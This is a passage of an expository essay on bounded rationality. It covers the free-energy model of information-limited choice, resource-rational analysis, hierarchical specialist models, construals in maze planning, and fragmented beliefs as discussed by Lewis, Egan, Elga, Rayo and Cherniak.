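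$$p(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_{x'} p_0(x')\,e^{\beta U(x')}}.$$

Suppose there are two actions with utilities of 1 and 0, equal prior probabilities, and $\beta = 1$. The agent chooses the better action with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73.1%. The divergence is 0.111 nats, so its net value is 0.731 − 0.111 = 0.620. Choosing the better action every time would raise the divergence to 0.693 nats and lower the net value to 0.307, which is less than the 0.5 the agent would get by tossing a coin.

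The price of one nat, in units of utility, is $1/\beta$. As $\beta$ rises, information gets cheaper and the agent makes fewer mistakes.

| $\beta$ | Chance of the better action | Divergence (nats) | Cost in utility | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.502 | 0.167 | 0.785 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.693 | 0.069 | 0.931 |

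At $\beta = 0$ the agent follows its prior, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it becomes the perfect maximiser of standard theory. An agent with good habits needs less information processing to choose well. If the prior gives the better action a probability of 90%, an agent with $\beta = 1$ chooses it 96.1% of the time and uses only 0.026 nats of information processing.

### Choosing without calculating the cost

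The formula does not restart the regress, according to Ortega and colleagues, because the agent never spends time calculating the best balance between utility and cost. It only tries to maximise its utility until something interrupts it, and the trade-off is an observer's description of the result.

An agent can produce exactly the right probabilities through a randomised form of satisficing. It draws an action at random from its prior and accepts it with probability $e^{\beta(U - U^*)}$, where $U^*$ is the highest utility available. If it rejects the action, it draws again. In the example with $\beta = 1$, it always accepts the better action when drawn and accepts the worse one 36.8% of the time. It ends up with the better action 73.1% of the time, after an average of 1.46 draws.

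The average number of draws depends on the proportion of good actions, not the total number of actions. With a million actions, half worth 1 and half worth 0, the agent would still need 1.46 draws on average. But it has to know $U^*$, and something has to set $\beta$.

With $\beta$ fixed, the agent doesn't have to decide separately how hard to think about each choice. If the better action is worth 2 instead of 1, the agent chooses it 88.1% of the time and the divergence nearly triples, to 0.328 nats.

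### Does divergence measure the real cost of computing?

The energy needed per nat of information varies from one device to another. Ortega and Braun compare the gas molecule in a box that gives Landauer's bound with a coin, a door and a train. Each can store one bit in its direction or position, but turning a train around takes far more energy than moving a molecule. Using a different $\beta$ for each device can account for this difference.

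Differences between methods are harder to allow for. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, compare two ways of finding an entry in a list. An agent can check the entries one by one or, if the list is sorted, check the middle entry, discard half the list and repeat. The divergence is the same in both cases, but for a million entries the first method takes about 500,000 comparisons on average and the second takes about 20.

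Divergence matches the number of halvings, but it greatly understates the work of an unstructured search. Suppose only one option is good and the agent draws options at random until it finds the good one. Going from a thousand options to a million raises the average number of draws from a thousand to a million, but it only doubles the divergence, from 6.9 to 13.8 nats.

The formula also leaves out the work of evaluating each option, which Ortega and colleagues assume takes a constant number of steps. Bets on the tenth and the trillionth digits of π are both choices among ten digits, so being certain takes 2.3 nats in either case. But a person can look up the tenth digit in a moment, while computing the trillionth takes a great deal of machine time, so a single $\beta$ can't describe both bets.

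Gottwald and Braun treat divergence as one of many possible measures of the effort a decision takes. In their theory, an elementary step of computing moves some probability from a less likely option to a more likely one, and any quantity that rises with every such step can measure this effort. Under many of these measures, an agent can lower the total by splitting a decision into stages. Divergence gives the same total however the agent splits the decision, so they suggest that it may be the minimum effort required. If so, it resembles Landauer's bound, which is correct but far below the energy real devices use.

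### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists have used the same ideas to explain human thinking. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, start from the problem that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. Assuming that people think as well as possible would narrow them down, but experiments since the 1970s have found dozens of systematic errors. For instance, people's estimates can shift towards an irrelevant number they have just seen. Psychologists can also build models from measurements of memory and attention, but too many mechanisms fit those measurements.

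Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to the human mind instead of a computer, asking which mechanism would make the best use of the mind's limited time and capacity. Researchers derive that mechanism from assumptions about the task and the mind's limits, then compare its behaviour with what people do. Some apparent errors may turn out to be worth accepting for a quick answer.

Critics of this kind of theory object that any behaviour is optimal under some cost function, and Ortega and colleagues themselves make the same point. Such a function is easy to find with the free-energy formula. Suppose someone chooses an action worth 0 over an action worth 1 nine times out of ten. With $\beta = 1$, the formula fits this behaviour perfectly if the person started with a habit of choosing the worse action 96.1% of the time.

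To make the theory testable, researchers should fix the costs before they look at the behaviour. If someone chooses the better of two actions 73.1% of the time, then with the same prior and $\beta$, the formula predicts 88.1% when the stakes double and 95.3% when they triple. If the rate stayed at 73.1%, that would refute this version of the theory. Lieder and Griffiths likewise want the limits to come from independent measurements of the mind, and they criticise earlier work on bounded rationality for rarely specifying which limits it meant.

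This answers the objection only if researchers keep to the limits they started with. When a prediction fails, they can conclude either that the mind is not optimal or that they misjudged its limits, and the second conclusion lets them adjust the limits and try again. In the commentary *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, Rahnev (2020) warned that the method sometimes seems to turn into a claim that people really are resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) replied that resource-rational analysis is a methodological advance that helps explain how people think, why they differ and how they could improve. As a method, it can be useful even if people fall well short of the optimum.

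Recent experiments on underfed mice show that a model's fit can depend on which limit it assumes. A model in which the energy supply determines how much energy goes to precise vision fits the loss of precision in underfed males, but not its recovery when they got extra leptin and no extra food. A model in which leptin determines this fits both results, and the females' results too. But the researchers learned about leptin's role from these same experiments, so the leptin model still needs a test on new data.

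## When does one agent do better with several small models than with one?

An agent that can process only a little information may have to treat different situations alike. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (Genewein and Braun, 2013) gives an example with two equally likely tasks, A and B. One action gives a utility of 1 in task A and 0 in task B, another gives 1 in B and 0 in A, and a third gives 0.7 in both. The agent maximises its average utility minus a penalty of 1/β for each nat of information, as in the free-energy formula. When β is 100, the penalty is small and the agent always takes the action that suits the task. When β is 1, it always takes the third action, so it doesn't need to know which task it faces.

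The change happens when β is about 1.8. At that point, an agent that uses the two special actions picks the right one 86% of the time, but after a penalty of 0.16 for the information it uses, it is left with 0.7, the same as it would get from the compromise.

Such an agent might instead keep two small models, one for each task, and a selector that picks between them. But the selector also needs information about the task, so this may not save anything.

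### The two-stage scheme

Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, extended the free-energy formula to agents with several parts. In their two-stage scheme, the selector looks at situation $s$ and picks model $m$ with probability $p(m \mid s)$. The model then picks action $a$ with probability $p(a \mid s, m)$. The agent maximises

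$$\mathbb{E}[U(s,a)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta_1}\,I(S;M) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta_2}\,I(S;A \mid M).$$

$I(S;M)$ is the information about the situation that the selector uses to pick a model. $I(S;A \mid M)$ is the further information that the chosen model uses to pick an action. The two stages can have different penalties per unit of information, $1/\beta_1$ and $1/\beta_2$.

The original formula charged the agent for moving away from a fixed prior policy. In the new one, the agent can also choose its prior. If it starts from some prior $q(a)$ in every situation, its average divergence from that prior is

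$$\sum_s p(s)\, D\big(p(a \mid s)\,\|\,q(a)\big) = I(S;A) + D\big(p(a)\,\|\,q(a)\big),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $p(a)$ is how often the agent takes each action overall. The last term is smallest, at zero, when $q(a) = p(a)$. The cheapest prior is therefore the agent's own average behaviour, and the remaining cost is the mutual information.

The solution works backwards from the action. Once the selector has picked model $m$, the agent faces the old one-stage problem with that model's habits, $p(a \mid m)$, as its prior. The answer is the old one:

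$$p(a \mid s,m) \propto p(a \mid m)\,e^{\beta_2 U(s,a)}.$$

Let $F(s,m)$ be the average utility that model $m$ earns in situation $s$, minus the cost of its information. The selector's problem has the same form as the model's, with models in place of actions and $F$ in place of utility, so

$$p(m \mid s) \propto p(m)\,e^{\beta_1 F(s,m)}.$$

The habits $p(m)$ and $p(a \mid m)$ are averages of this behaviour, and the behaviour depends on the habits, so a program can start with guesses and recalculate each from the other in turn. When a model often handles certain situations, its habits come to suit them. Using it there then takes less processing, so the selector picks it for those situations more often.

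This process doesn't always find the best division. If two models start out identical, the selector has no basis for choosing between them in any situation, so both get the same mixture of situations and stay identical. A small random difference at the start is enough to avoid this.

### Four situations and two bits

Suppose an agent faces one of four equally likely situations. Each has a different right action, which earns 1, and every other action earns 0. The agent needs 2 bits of information about the situation to be right every time.

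A single policy limited to 1 bit does best by spreading its mistakes evenly over the three wrong actions. If it is right with probability $p$, its actions carry

$$I(S;A) = 2 - h(p) - (1-p)\log_2 3$$

bits about the situation, where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. This equals 1 bit when $p$ is about 0.81, so the policy is right at most about 81% of the time. A real device might do much worse, because 1 bit of mutual information is not the same as one two-state switch. If the action depends only on such a switch, the agent can be right at most half the time.

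The agent now has two specialists, one for situations 1 and 2 and the other for situations 3 and 4. The selector needs 1 bit to pick the right specialist, which then needs 1 bit to tell its two situations apart. The agent is always right, even though no part handles more than 1 bit.

The total is still 2 bits, so this arrangement divides the work without reducing it. The same is true of every arrangement that is always right and wastes no information.

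| Number of models | Bits the selector uses | Bits the chosen model uses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With four models, each model always takes the same action and the selector does all the work.

By the chain rule for mutual information, the two costs add up to the information that the model and the action together carry about the situation:

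$$I(S;M) + I(S;A \mid M) = I(S;M,A) \;\ge\; I(S;A).$$

The right-hand side is the information that a single policy with the same behaviour would use. If each bit carries the same penalty in both stages and neither stage has its own limit, dividing the work can't help. For example, when $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both 3, the selector picks the right specialist 91.3% of the time, and that specialist then takes the right action 95.3% of the time. The agent is therefore right 87.0% of the time, and its net value is 0.584. A single policy with $\beta = 3$ has the same accuracy and net value.

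### Conditions for a gain

Several models are worth having when each part of the agent has its own limit, as in the example with 1-bit parts. Adding stages lets the agent handle more situations; three 1-bit stages can handle eight. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) applies the same free-energy principle to larger systems of limited agents.

Using several small models can also be worthwhile when selecting a model takes less computation than using it. Recognising which language someone is speaking takes only a few words and is much easier than understanding what they say, so a bilingual listener can select the right vocabulary and grammar with little effort. But if one stage takes less computation and has no limit, it should do everything. With enough models, a simple selector would do the whole job by picking from a list of fixed responses.

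Dividing the work can also save time even when it saves no information. Genewein and colleagues show that an agent that draws options at random until it accepts one needs at least $e^D$ draws on average, where $D$ is the divergence in nats. If only one option in a million is good, that means a million draws. If the options come in a thousand groups of a thousand, the agent can look for the right group and then search inside it, which takes about 2,000 draws. The total divergence is the same, but each stage covers only half of it, and the number of draws in a stage grows exponentially with that stage's divergence. This saves time only if the agent can recognise the right group without searching through it.

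The selector is also a new source of mistakes. In the example with four situations, a specialist that is perfect in its own pair of situations is always wrong in the other pair, so the agent is right only as often as its selector. If the selector is right less than 81% of the time, the best 1-bit policy without specialists does better.

Sometimes one small model is enough because the agent can keep changing it. The agent that tracked a slowly changing light did this and was wrong only for a second after each change. If the light changed every second, the same agent would be wrong every time. Separate models are suitable when situations alternate quickly and the agent can recognise them.

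### Specialists that learn their own roles

Hihn, Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *An Information-theoretic On-line Learning Principle for Specialization in Hierarchical Decision-Making Systems*, turned the scheme into a learning method. The program adjusts the selector and the specialists together, using only the rewards and the information costs, so nobody has to decide which situations each specialist handles.

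The specialists in these experiments were linear, meaning each one's response was a weighted sum of its inputs. In one test, the system had to keep a randomly disturbed quantity near zero. A positive control signal pushed the quantity up when it was above zero and down when it was below, so a linear controller that worked on one side would push the quantity further from zero on the other.

The system learned two controllers that responded with strengths of 9.99 and −9.71. An engineer who knew the rules in advance would have used 11.05 and −11.05. The selector used the two controllers 55% and 45% of the time, and its choices carried about 0.85 bits of information about the state. Perfectly consistent switching in those proportions would carry 0.99 bits.

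A harder test was to swing up a pendulum with two joints and keep it balanced. One linear controller couldn't do this. Hihn and colleagues gave the system five, and it learned to use three distinct ones, which pushed left, pushed right and did nothing. It eventually performed as well as a neural network controller with three layers. This comparison makes the linear controllers look somewhat better than they were, because the system still needed a complicated function, itself a neural network, to choose among them.

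Hihn and Braun (2020), in *Specialization in Hierarchical Learning Systems*, found that extra specialists helped only when the problem was too hard for one. When points of one class formed a ring around points of another, a single linear classifier did no better than chance because no straight line separates the two classes, and adding specialists raised the accuracy. On the easier problem of two interlocking half-moons, one classifier did nearly as well as four. When the data fell into four clusters and the system had eight specialists, the selector used only four of them.

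They also tested the method on Omniglot, a dataset of more than 1,600 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The system received a few drawings of an unfamiliar character and as many of other characters, then had to classify new drawings as showing that character or not. Random guessing would be right half the time. The selector assigned each character to one specialist, a small neural network with a single block of layers for detecting visual patterns.

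The table compares the percentage of correct answers with that of single networks. MAML is a method for training a network to adapt to a new task in a few steps.

| Drawings of the new character | One block, ordinary training | One block, MAML | 4 specialists | 16 specialists | Four blocks, MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.6 | 81.2 | 75.8 | 82.8 | 95.2 |
| 5 | 54.1 | 88.0 | 75.5 | 85.2 | 99.0 |
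| 10 | 55.8 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 95.9 | 99.2 |

Sixteen specialists did far better than one small network with ordinary training. Hihn and Braun describe the specialists as better than all the one-block networks, but the one-block network trained with MAML did better than they did when there were five drawings. A single network with four blocks beat the specialists every time. The experiment therefore supports using specialists only when the agent can't run a larger network.

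The selector also tended to send characters from the same alphabet to the same specialist, without being given any information about alphabets. With 16 specialists, it used between 3.1 and 3.3 of a possible 4 bits to choose among them.

The penalties on using information need careful tuning. If the penalty on the specialists is too high, they learn nothing, and if it is too low, nothing pushes them to specialise. Hihn and Braun tried a range of values and kept the ones that worked best, so they didn't work out from the theory in advance how to divide the work. They also report that the method needs a lot of experience when it learns from rewards.

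### How much information a selector must pass on

A selector has to carry some information about the situation to the rest of the agent. Kim (2026), in *Contextual Information Allocation in Shared-State Cognitive Models*, gives a lower limit on how much. The setting has four variables:

- $C$ is the context, such as the instructions a person has received.
- $S$ is an internal state that the agent uses in every context.
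- $O$ is the agent's response.
- $M$ is an auxiliary variable that carries the context to the response, such as a selector's choice.

Kim assumes that the context affects the response only through $S$ and $M$. For someone who knows both, the context gives no further information about the response, so $I(C;O \mid S,M) = 0$. The result is

$$I(C;O \mid S) \;\le\; I(C;M \mid S),$$

and the right-hand side is never more than $H(M \mid S)$, the entropy that $M$ has left once the state is known. The quantity on the left measures how much the response still depends on the context at that point. The auxiliary variable must carry at least that much information.

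The proof uses the chain rule to split the information that $M$ and $O$ together carry about the context in two different ways:

$$I(C;M \mid S) + I(C;O \mid S,M) \;=\; I(C;O \mid S) + I(C;M \mid S,O).$$

The second term on the left is zero by assumption. The last term on the right can't be negative, so $I(C;M \mid S)$ is at least as large as $I(C;O \mid S)$. The final part of the result holds because a variable can't carry more information than its entropy.

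Kim's example is a memory test in which people say whether an item is "old", meaning they have seen it before. The payments encourage them to answer "old" in one context and to be cautious in the other. For illustration, suppose that people with the same strength of memory say "old" 80% of the time in the first context and 20% in the second.

If the contexts are equally likely, "old" and "new" are equally common overall, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the context is known, 0.722 bits remain. The mutual information between the answer and the context is therefore 0.278 bits, and $M$ must carry at least that much information about the context.

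The simplest choice is for $M$ to copy the context, which takes 1 bit. Other choices show how much the limit rules out.

| What $M$ records | Bits about the context | Entropy of $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| The context itself | 1 | 1 |
| An answer drawn in advance with the right odds | 0.278 | 1 |
| In the first context only, three times in four, a note to say "old" | 0.549 | 0.954 |

In the last row, a person without the note says "old" 20% of the time, which gives the right odds in both contexts. If the answer is drawn in advance, $M$ carries the minimum of 0.278 bits about the context but still takes a full bit to store. Kim proves that the entropy of $M$ in this example is always above 0.278 bits.

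The mathematics is standard, as Kim acknowledges, and the result applies only to agents built in this way. An agent can avoid $M$ by using a state that already includes the context, or by making its response rule depend directly on the context. The measured dependence also changes with the choice of $S$, so behaviour alone doesn't show where a mind stores its context. The bound is useful for checking a proposed design. For example, the figures above refute any theory in which a 0.1-bit signal switches people between the two payment schemes.

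Kim also warns against reading quantum physics into the result. In quantum theory, contextuality means roughly that the observed statistics could not come from a set of values that stay fixed regardless of which other measurements are made alongside them. A positive value of $I(C;O \mid S)$ doesn't show this, since the people in the memory test would have one simply because they respond to money.

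### Switching goals with one shared state

A model can respond to different contexts without a separate memory for each. *Contextual Control without Memory Growth in a Context-Switching Task* (Kim, April 2026) compared three neural networks that had to navigate a 9-by-9 maze. Each network saw only the 3-by-3 area around its position. The maze had two possible goals, and the correct one changed once during each attempt. A network got credit for the second goal only if it had reached the first.

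All three designs had a recurrent state, a list of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next:

- The labelled network received a signal at every step that showed the current context.
- The memory network received no such signal, but had between 8 and 64 numbers in its state in addition to the basic 32.
- The intervention network kept 32 numbers and built its state without the signal. The signal then selected one of two learned transformations, which slightly changed the state before the network chose a move.

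The intervention network comes closest to a selector with two small models, although both contexts share most of the network. Kim trained each design ten times from different random starting points. The table shows how many of the ten runs reached both goals.

| Design | Goals A then B, switch at step 25 | Goals B then A, switch at step 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 10 | 10 |
| Intervention | 9 | 7 |
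| Memory, 8 extra numbers | 8 | 4 |
| Memory, 16 extra numbers | 10 | 9 |
| Memory, 32 extra numbers | 10 | 6 |
| Memory, 64 extra numbers | 10 | 8 |

The intervention network did well without a larger state, but it never beat the labelled network or the best memory network. With only ten runs of each design, the difference between seven and nine successes could easily be chance. So could much of the variation among the memory networks, which makes the results weak evidence for Kim's view that adding memory doesn't steadily improve performance.

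The task was also easier than it looks. Within each column of the table, the order of the goals and the time of the switch never changed. A memory network could learn to count steps or detect that it had reached the first goal, so it didn't need the context. When Kim tested the networks on switch times absent from training, they generalized only partly. The intervention network also stores more than its small state suggests, because its two transformations contain 2,048 adjustable numbers.

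Kim then estimated how much the chance of reaching the correct goal on the next step depended on the context, given the network's state. For the intervention network, the estimates were 0.034 bits in one condition and 0.046 in the other, out of a possible 1 bit. Kim suggests they are small because most steps are ordinary navigation, where the context makes little difference. The estimates show that the context affected the network's behaviour beyond what the shared state determined, as designed. They don't test the bound, because it is a theorem.

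### People who simplify mazes to suit the task

An agent with several small models must decide what each should leave out. According to *The Value of Abstraction*, good abstractions simplify a model while keeping the information that matters for decisions. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated predator that meets animals of nine sizes, three small, three medium and three large. It can hunt the small and medium animals but must flee from the large ones, and it has special ways of hunting particular small animals.

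When the penalty for processing information was small, the best perception used about 2 bits. It told the small animals apart, but treated all medium animals alike and all large animals alike. When Genewein and colleagues made the penalty ten times larger in the stage that chooses actions, it outweighed the benefit of using different hunting methods. The best perception then distinguished only prey from predators. Both versions had the same animals, so the difference came from what the predator could do with the information.

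Mark Ho, David Abel and colleagues (2022) tested whether people simplify in a similar way, in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, published in *Nature*. Their participants moved a dot through mazes on a screen, from a starting square to a goal, past a number of block-shaped obstacles. The theory was that people don't plan with all the obstacles in mind. They pick a subset $c$, which Ho and colleagues call a construal, and plan as if the others weren't there. The value of a construal is

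$$V(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the plan that the simplified maze leads to, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan works in the real maze, and $C(c)$ is the number of obstacles in the construal.

For example, suppose a maze has seven obstacles, the shortest route takes 12 steps, and the agent loses 1 point for each step and for each obstacle it includes in its construal. Planning with all seven obstacles gives a value of −12 − 7 = −19. If only two of the obstacles affect the choice of route, planning with those two gives −12 − 2 = −14. Planning with none might lead into a dead end and take 20 steps, for a value of −20. The best construal therefore contains two obstacles. If the goal moves to another corner, two different obstacles may matter.

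After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of those the theory said they should include. The researchers also used mazes in which an obstacle far from the best route mattered because it blocked an alternative, to check that people weren't simply noticing whatever they passed. In some versions, the obstacles disappeared once the participant started to move, so people had to plan in advance. In others, participants had to remember where the obstacles had been, or could see them only by moving the mouse over them. The theory's predictions held up across these tests and explained differences that rival accounts, such as distance from the route and step-by-step search, did not.

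These results are good evidence that people use different partial models of a scene for different tasks, but they are less informative about how people find the right one. To apply the formula directly, someone in a maze with seven obstacles would have to compare 128 possible construals and work out how well the plan from each would do in the full maze. That takes much more effort than planning once with every obstacle included. People must use some shortcut that approximates the formula, such as adding an obstacle when a tentative plan runs into it.

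The formula also treats each maze separately, although a person who has just used one simplification may be slow to abandon it. In *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (2023), Ho, Jonathan Cohen and Thomas Griffiths gave people problems that allowed different kinds of simplification. A model that penalized both detail and switching explained people's good choices, mistakes and response times. In the two-stage scheme, the selector's penalty does not depend on which model it used last. With a penalty for switching, an agent may do best to keep a poor model for one more decision, particularly if the situation is about to change back.

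### Translating between high-level and low-level models

A limited agent's models can also differ in how detailed they are. A driver thinks about towns and motorways when planning a journey, but about lanes and mirrors when overtaking. Genewein and colleagues show how such levels of detail can arise from limited information. In their example, a shop sees which of 13 products a customer has bought and recommends something else. Recommending the ideal product for that purchase earns 3, the best-seller in the same category 2.2, and the best-seller in the same broad department 1.6.

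If all purchases are equally likely, the shop needs about 1 bit to identify the department, 2 bits to identify the category and 3.7 bits to identify the product. With a β of 1.3, the shop does best to recommend by category for ten of the 13 products. As the penalty on information falls, it switches to recommending specific products, often jumping suddenly from one level to the next.

Each decision in this example stands alone, so the shop never has to predict one purchase from another. An agent that predicts the future at two levels has to make them agree. Let $f$ be the low-level law that turns the world's present state $x$ into the next one, and let $\tau$ be the summary that the high-level model uses. The high-level model needs a law $g$ of its own that works on summaries alone:

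$$\tau(f(x)) = g(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The agent must get the same answer whether it runs the detailed model and then summarises the result, or summarises first and then runs the simple model.

For some summaries, no law gives the next value from the current value alone. Imagine ten cells in a ring, each on or off. At every step, cells that are on stay on, and each turns on the cell to its right. The summary is the number of cells that are on. When exactly two cells are on, the next total is three if they are neighbours and four if they aren't, so the current total doesn't determine the next one.

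The high-level model could give odds instead. Of the 45 possible pairs of cells, ten are neighbours, so if every pair is equally likely, the next total has a 22% chance of being three and a 78% chance of being four. But those odds depend on how the ring reached its present state. If the total has just gone from two to three, all three cells must be side by side, and the next total is certain to be four. An agent that keeps only the current total loses this information. It could also record the number of separate groups, which is enough to predict the next total but not the one after, because groups may merge. To predict every step, it would also have to record the gaps between groups, and the summary would contain nearly all the detail it was meant to leave out.

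Demski and Garrabrant describe an embedded agent whose limited processing power forces it to use a less accurate, high-level model most of the time and decide when to switch to a more accurate one. The two models don't match perfectly and may contradict each other. A contradiction might be harmless, since the high-level model is only an approximation, or it might mean that one of the models needs correcting. Standard Bayesian reasoning gives little guidance here because it assumes a single set of hypotheses, each describing the whole world.

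The two-stage scheme doesn't solve this problem either. Its selector needs $F(s,m)$, which measures how well each model does in each situation. A driver who follows a motorway map can learn from experience that the map is unreliable in heavy snow. But if a bridge has collapsed for the first time, the driver has no reason, from the map or from past journeys, to look more closely. The agent could check its high-level model against the detailed one at every step, but then it would have to run the detailed model all the time.

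Translation is hardest when the agent's goals use high-level terms. Someone might tell a robot to collect diamonds when its model of the world contains only kinds of stone. If the robot later learns that everything is made of atoms, its new model contains carbon atoms in various arrangements but nothing labelled "diamond". The robot has to decide whether a diamond with a few atoms out of place still counts, and whether to include the grit on a saw blade. Researchers call this an ontological crisis. Better predictions don't resolve it, because the old and new models can predict all the same observations without determining which arrangements of atoms the robot should collect.

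## How can one mind hold belief states that disagree?

People can hold contradictory beliefs for years without noticing. In 1982, the philosopher David Lewis gave an example from his own life. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but not all three.

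In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan imagines how someone with these beliefs might behave. When asked on Nassau Street which way is north, the person points across the street. When asked on the train, the person points along the track. In both places, the person says the street and the railway are parallel.

No single probability function describes this person. At most two of the three beliefs can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 2, and at least one must have a probability of two-thirds or less. Someone only two-thirds sure would hesitate, but he points confidently each time. On the train he acts as if the tracks almost certainly run north–south, and on the street he acts as if they almost certainly don't.

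Dropping the laws of probability and letting Lewis be nearly certain of all three beliefs wouldn't help. Egan points out that it is unclear how someone who thought Princeton had an impossible shape would act. Lewis acted in each place like someone with an ordinary, consistent picture of the town, and didn't wander at random or study unusual geometries.

Lewis explained this as fragmentation, in which one mind's beliefs are divided into separate states that guide behaviour in different contexts. In one fragment the street and the railway both run north–south, and in the other they both run east–west. Each fragment is consistent, and both include the belief that the street and the railway are parallel. Egan borrows the philosopher Seth Yalcin's comparison of a person's beliefs to an atlas, with each fragment as one of its maps.

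Robert Stalnaker developed a similar view in his 1984 book *Inquiry*. For Stalnaker, a belief state is something that explains a person's behaviour in certain situations, so a person can be in two stable belief states at once. In Egan's version of one of Stalnaker's examples, a man plays excellent chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice. One belief state explains his moves, and another explains the advice he gives at the same moment.

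A full description of a person must state both which maps the person has and when they use each one. Someone who used Lewis's east–west map on the train and his north–south map on the street would have the same maps as Lewis but point in different directions. If Lewis is on the train and on the street equally often, his choice of map depends on 1 bit of information about where he is. Kim's 2026 inequality implies that something other than the beliefs he uses everywhere must carry that bit.

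### Recognising an answer without being able to produce it

Fragmentation can also explain lapses that involve no contradiction. Egan describes Lucille, who has seen *The Sound of Music*. She says she doesn't know when someone asks her for the name of the youngest von Trapp child, but if asked whether it was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." Both questions require the same information.

Suppose a quiz pays \$10 for a right answer, deducts \$5 for a wrong one, and lets a player skip the question. When she has to come up with the name herself, ten names seem equally likely.

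| Question | Her probability for "Gretl" | Average result of answering "Gretl" or "yes" | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What was the name?" | 10% | −\$3.50 | pass |
| "Was it Gretl?" | 95% | +\$9.25 | say "yes" |

She couldn't make both choices if she assigned a single probability to Gretl. Passing on the open question makes sense only if that probability is at most 1/3, and answering "yes" makes sense only if it is at least 1/2. The mention of the name in the second question isn't what convinces her, because she would answer "no" to "Was it Marta?"

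Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, represent such people with an access table. Each row pairs a type of situation with the information the person can use immediately in it. Elga and Rayo compare memory to a telephone directory. A directory sorted by number contains the same entries as one sorted by name, but is far more useful to someone who has a number and wants to know whose it is.

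Their example is Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When he hears her name, he immediately gives the apartment number, but when he hears the number, he groans and can't remember the name. If he simply believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he doesn't believe it, he should fail at both.

Alternatively, Jack may have no belief until he hears her name, and then quickly form one. Elga and Rayo reply that something in his earlier state of mind must explain why he forms it so easily. If that something is a memory he can recall in response to one question but not the other, the explanation also has to specify what he can access in which conditions.

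Access tables can also distinguish people who are confused in different ways. One witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat, clean-shaven man. Another picks clean-shaven men but helps draw a bearded one. Both are confused about the beard, but a detective who knew only that couldn't predict whether either witness would pick a bearded man from a line-up.

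### The cost of searching a large memory

Cherniak argued in 1983, and again in his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*, that a mind like ours could not work without compartments. If he is right, Lewis's fragments are not simply a defect that a more careful person would have corrected.

People can think about only a few items at a time, and in his model only those items can affect what they do or combine to produce a conclusion. They have to retrieve everything else from a store too large to search completely in time to act. Searching a random part of it would rarely turn up anything useful, so people must keep related beliefs together and search only the compartments that seem relevant.

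Beliefs in different compartments rarely come to mind together, so contradictions between them can go unnoticed. Cherniak's estimate of three million items in a human mind gives 4.5 trillion pairs. If the items were divided into 1,000 equal compartments and compared only within each one, a person would have 4.5 billion pairs to check. That would cut the work by a factor of 1,000 but leave 99.9% of the pairs unchecked.

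The missed connections can be obvious. In one of Cherniak's examples, a man lights a match to see whether a petrol tank is empty. He knows that a flame can ignite petrol and that his match has a flame, but he is looking for a source of light, so he doesn't think about sources of ignition. Cherniak gives a similar explanation of why penicillin took so long to discover. For at least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered it, many microbiologists knew that mould left clear spots in their cultures and that a clear spot meant bacteria weren't growing. They seem not to have connected the two facts because they thought of the first as a matter of contamination and the second as a matter of theory.

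Cherniak argues that Smith still believed that matches can ignite things when he failed to act on that belief. People fail to act on their beliefs so often that a critic who said Smith had temporarily stopped believing this would have to describe them as constantly changing their minds. Smith's memory explains both why he forgets the danger here and why he remembers it when lighting a bonfire.

More compartments aren't always better. If they are too small, a person will often search the wrong one and miss useful conclusions. If a few large compartments hardly ever interact, they start to look like the minds of different people. Cherniak's argument shows that a large memory needs some compartments, but it doesn't show that human memories have the right ones.

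The argument also depends on search being slow. A computer can look through three million items in a fraction of a second, so it has less need of compartments to speed up search. But it still couldn't use a truth table to check all its beliefs for consistency.

### A decision theory with many probability functions

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) bases a theory of choice on access tables. In its opening example, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds. Moriarty has accidentally left a note with the answer nearby, and Watson should obviously look at it. But standard decision theory treats him as certain of every logical truth, including the answer, so it implies that he would gain nothing by looking.

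The theory could allow Watson's probabilities to break the usual laws, but some failures would still be irrational. He shouldn't think that "it is sunny and windy" is more probable than "it is sunny". It seems reasonable to require him to respect obvious steps like this one without requiring him to see everything that follows from them. Elga and Rayo show that a single set of probabilities can't do this. Let $q$ be his probabilities and let $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_n$ be the lines of a proof in which each line obviously follows from the one before. If he respects every step, then

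$$q(A_1) \le q(A_2) \le \dots \le q(A_n),$$

so $q(A_1) \le q(A_n)$, however hard it is to see that the last line follows from the first.

They therefore give Watson a family of probability functions. Each function $P_c$ belongs to a choice condition $c$, a type of situation in which he has to choose. In condition $c$, he should take the action with the highest expected utility according to $P_c$. If he has only one choice condition, this is the standard rule.

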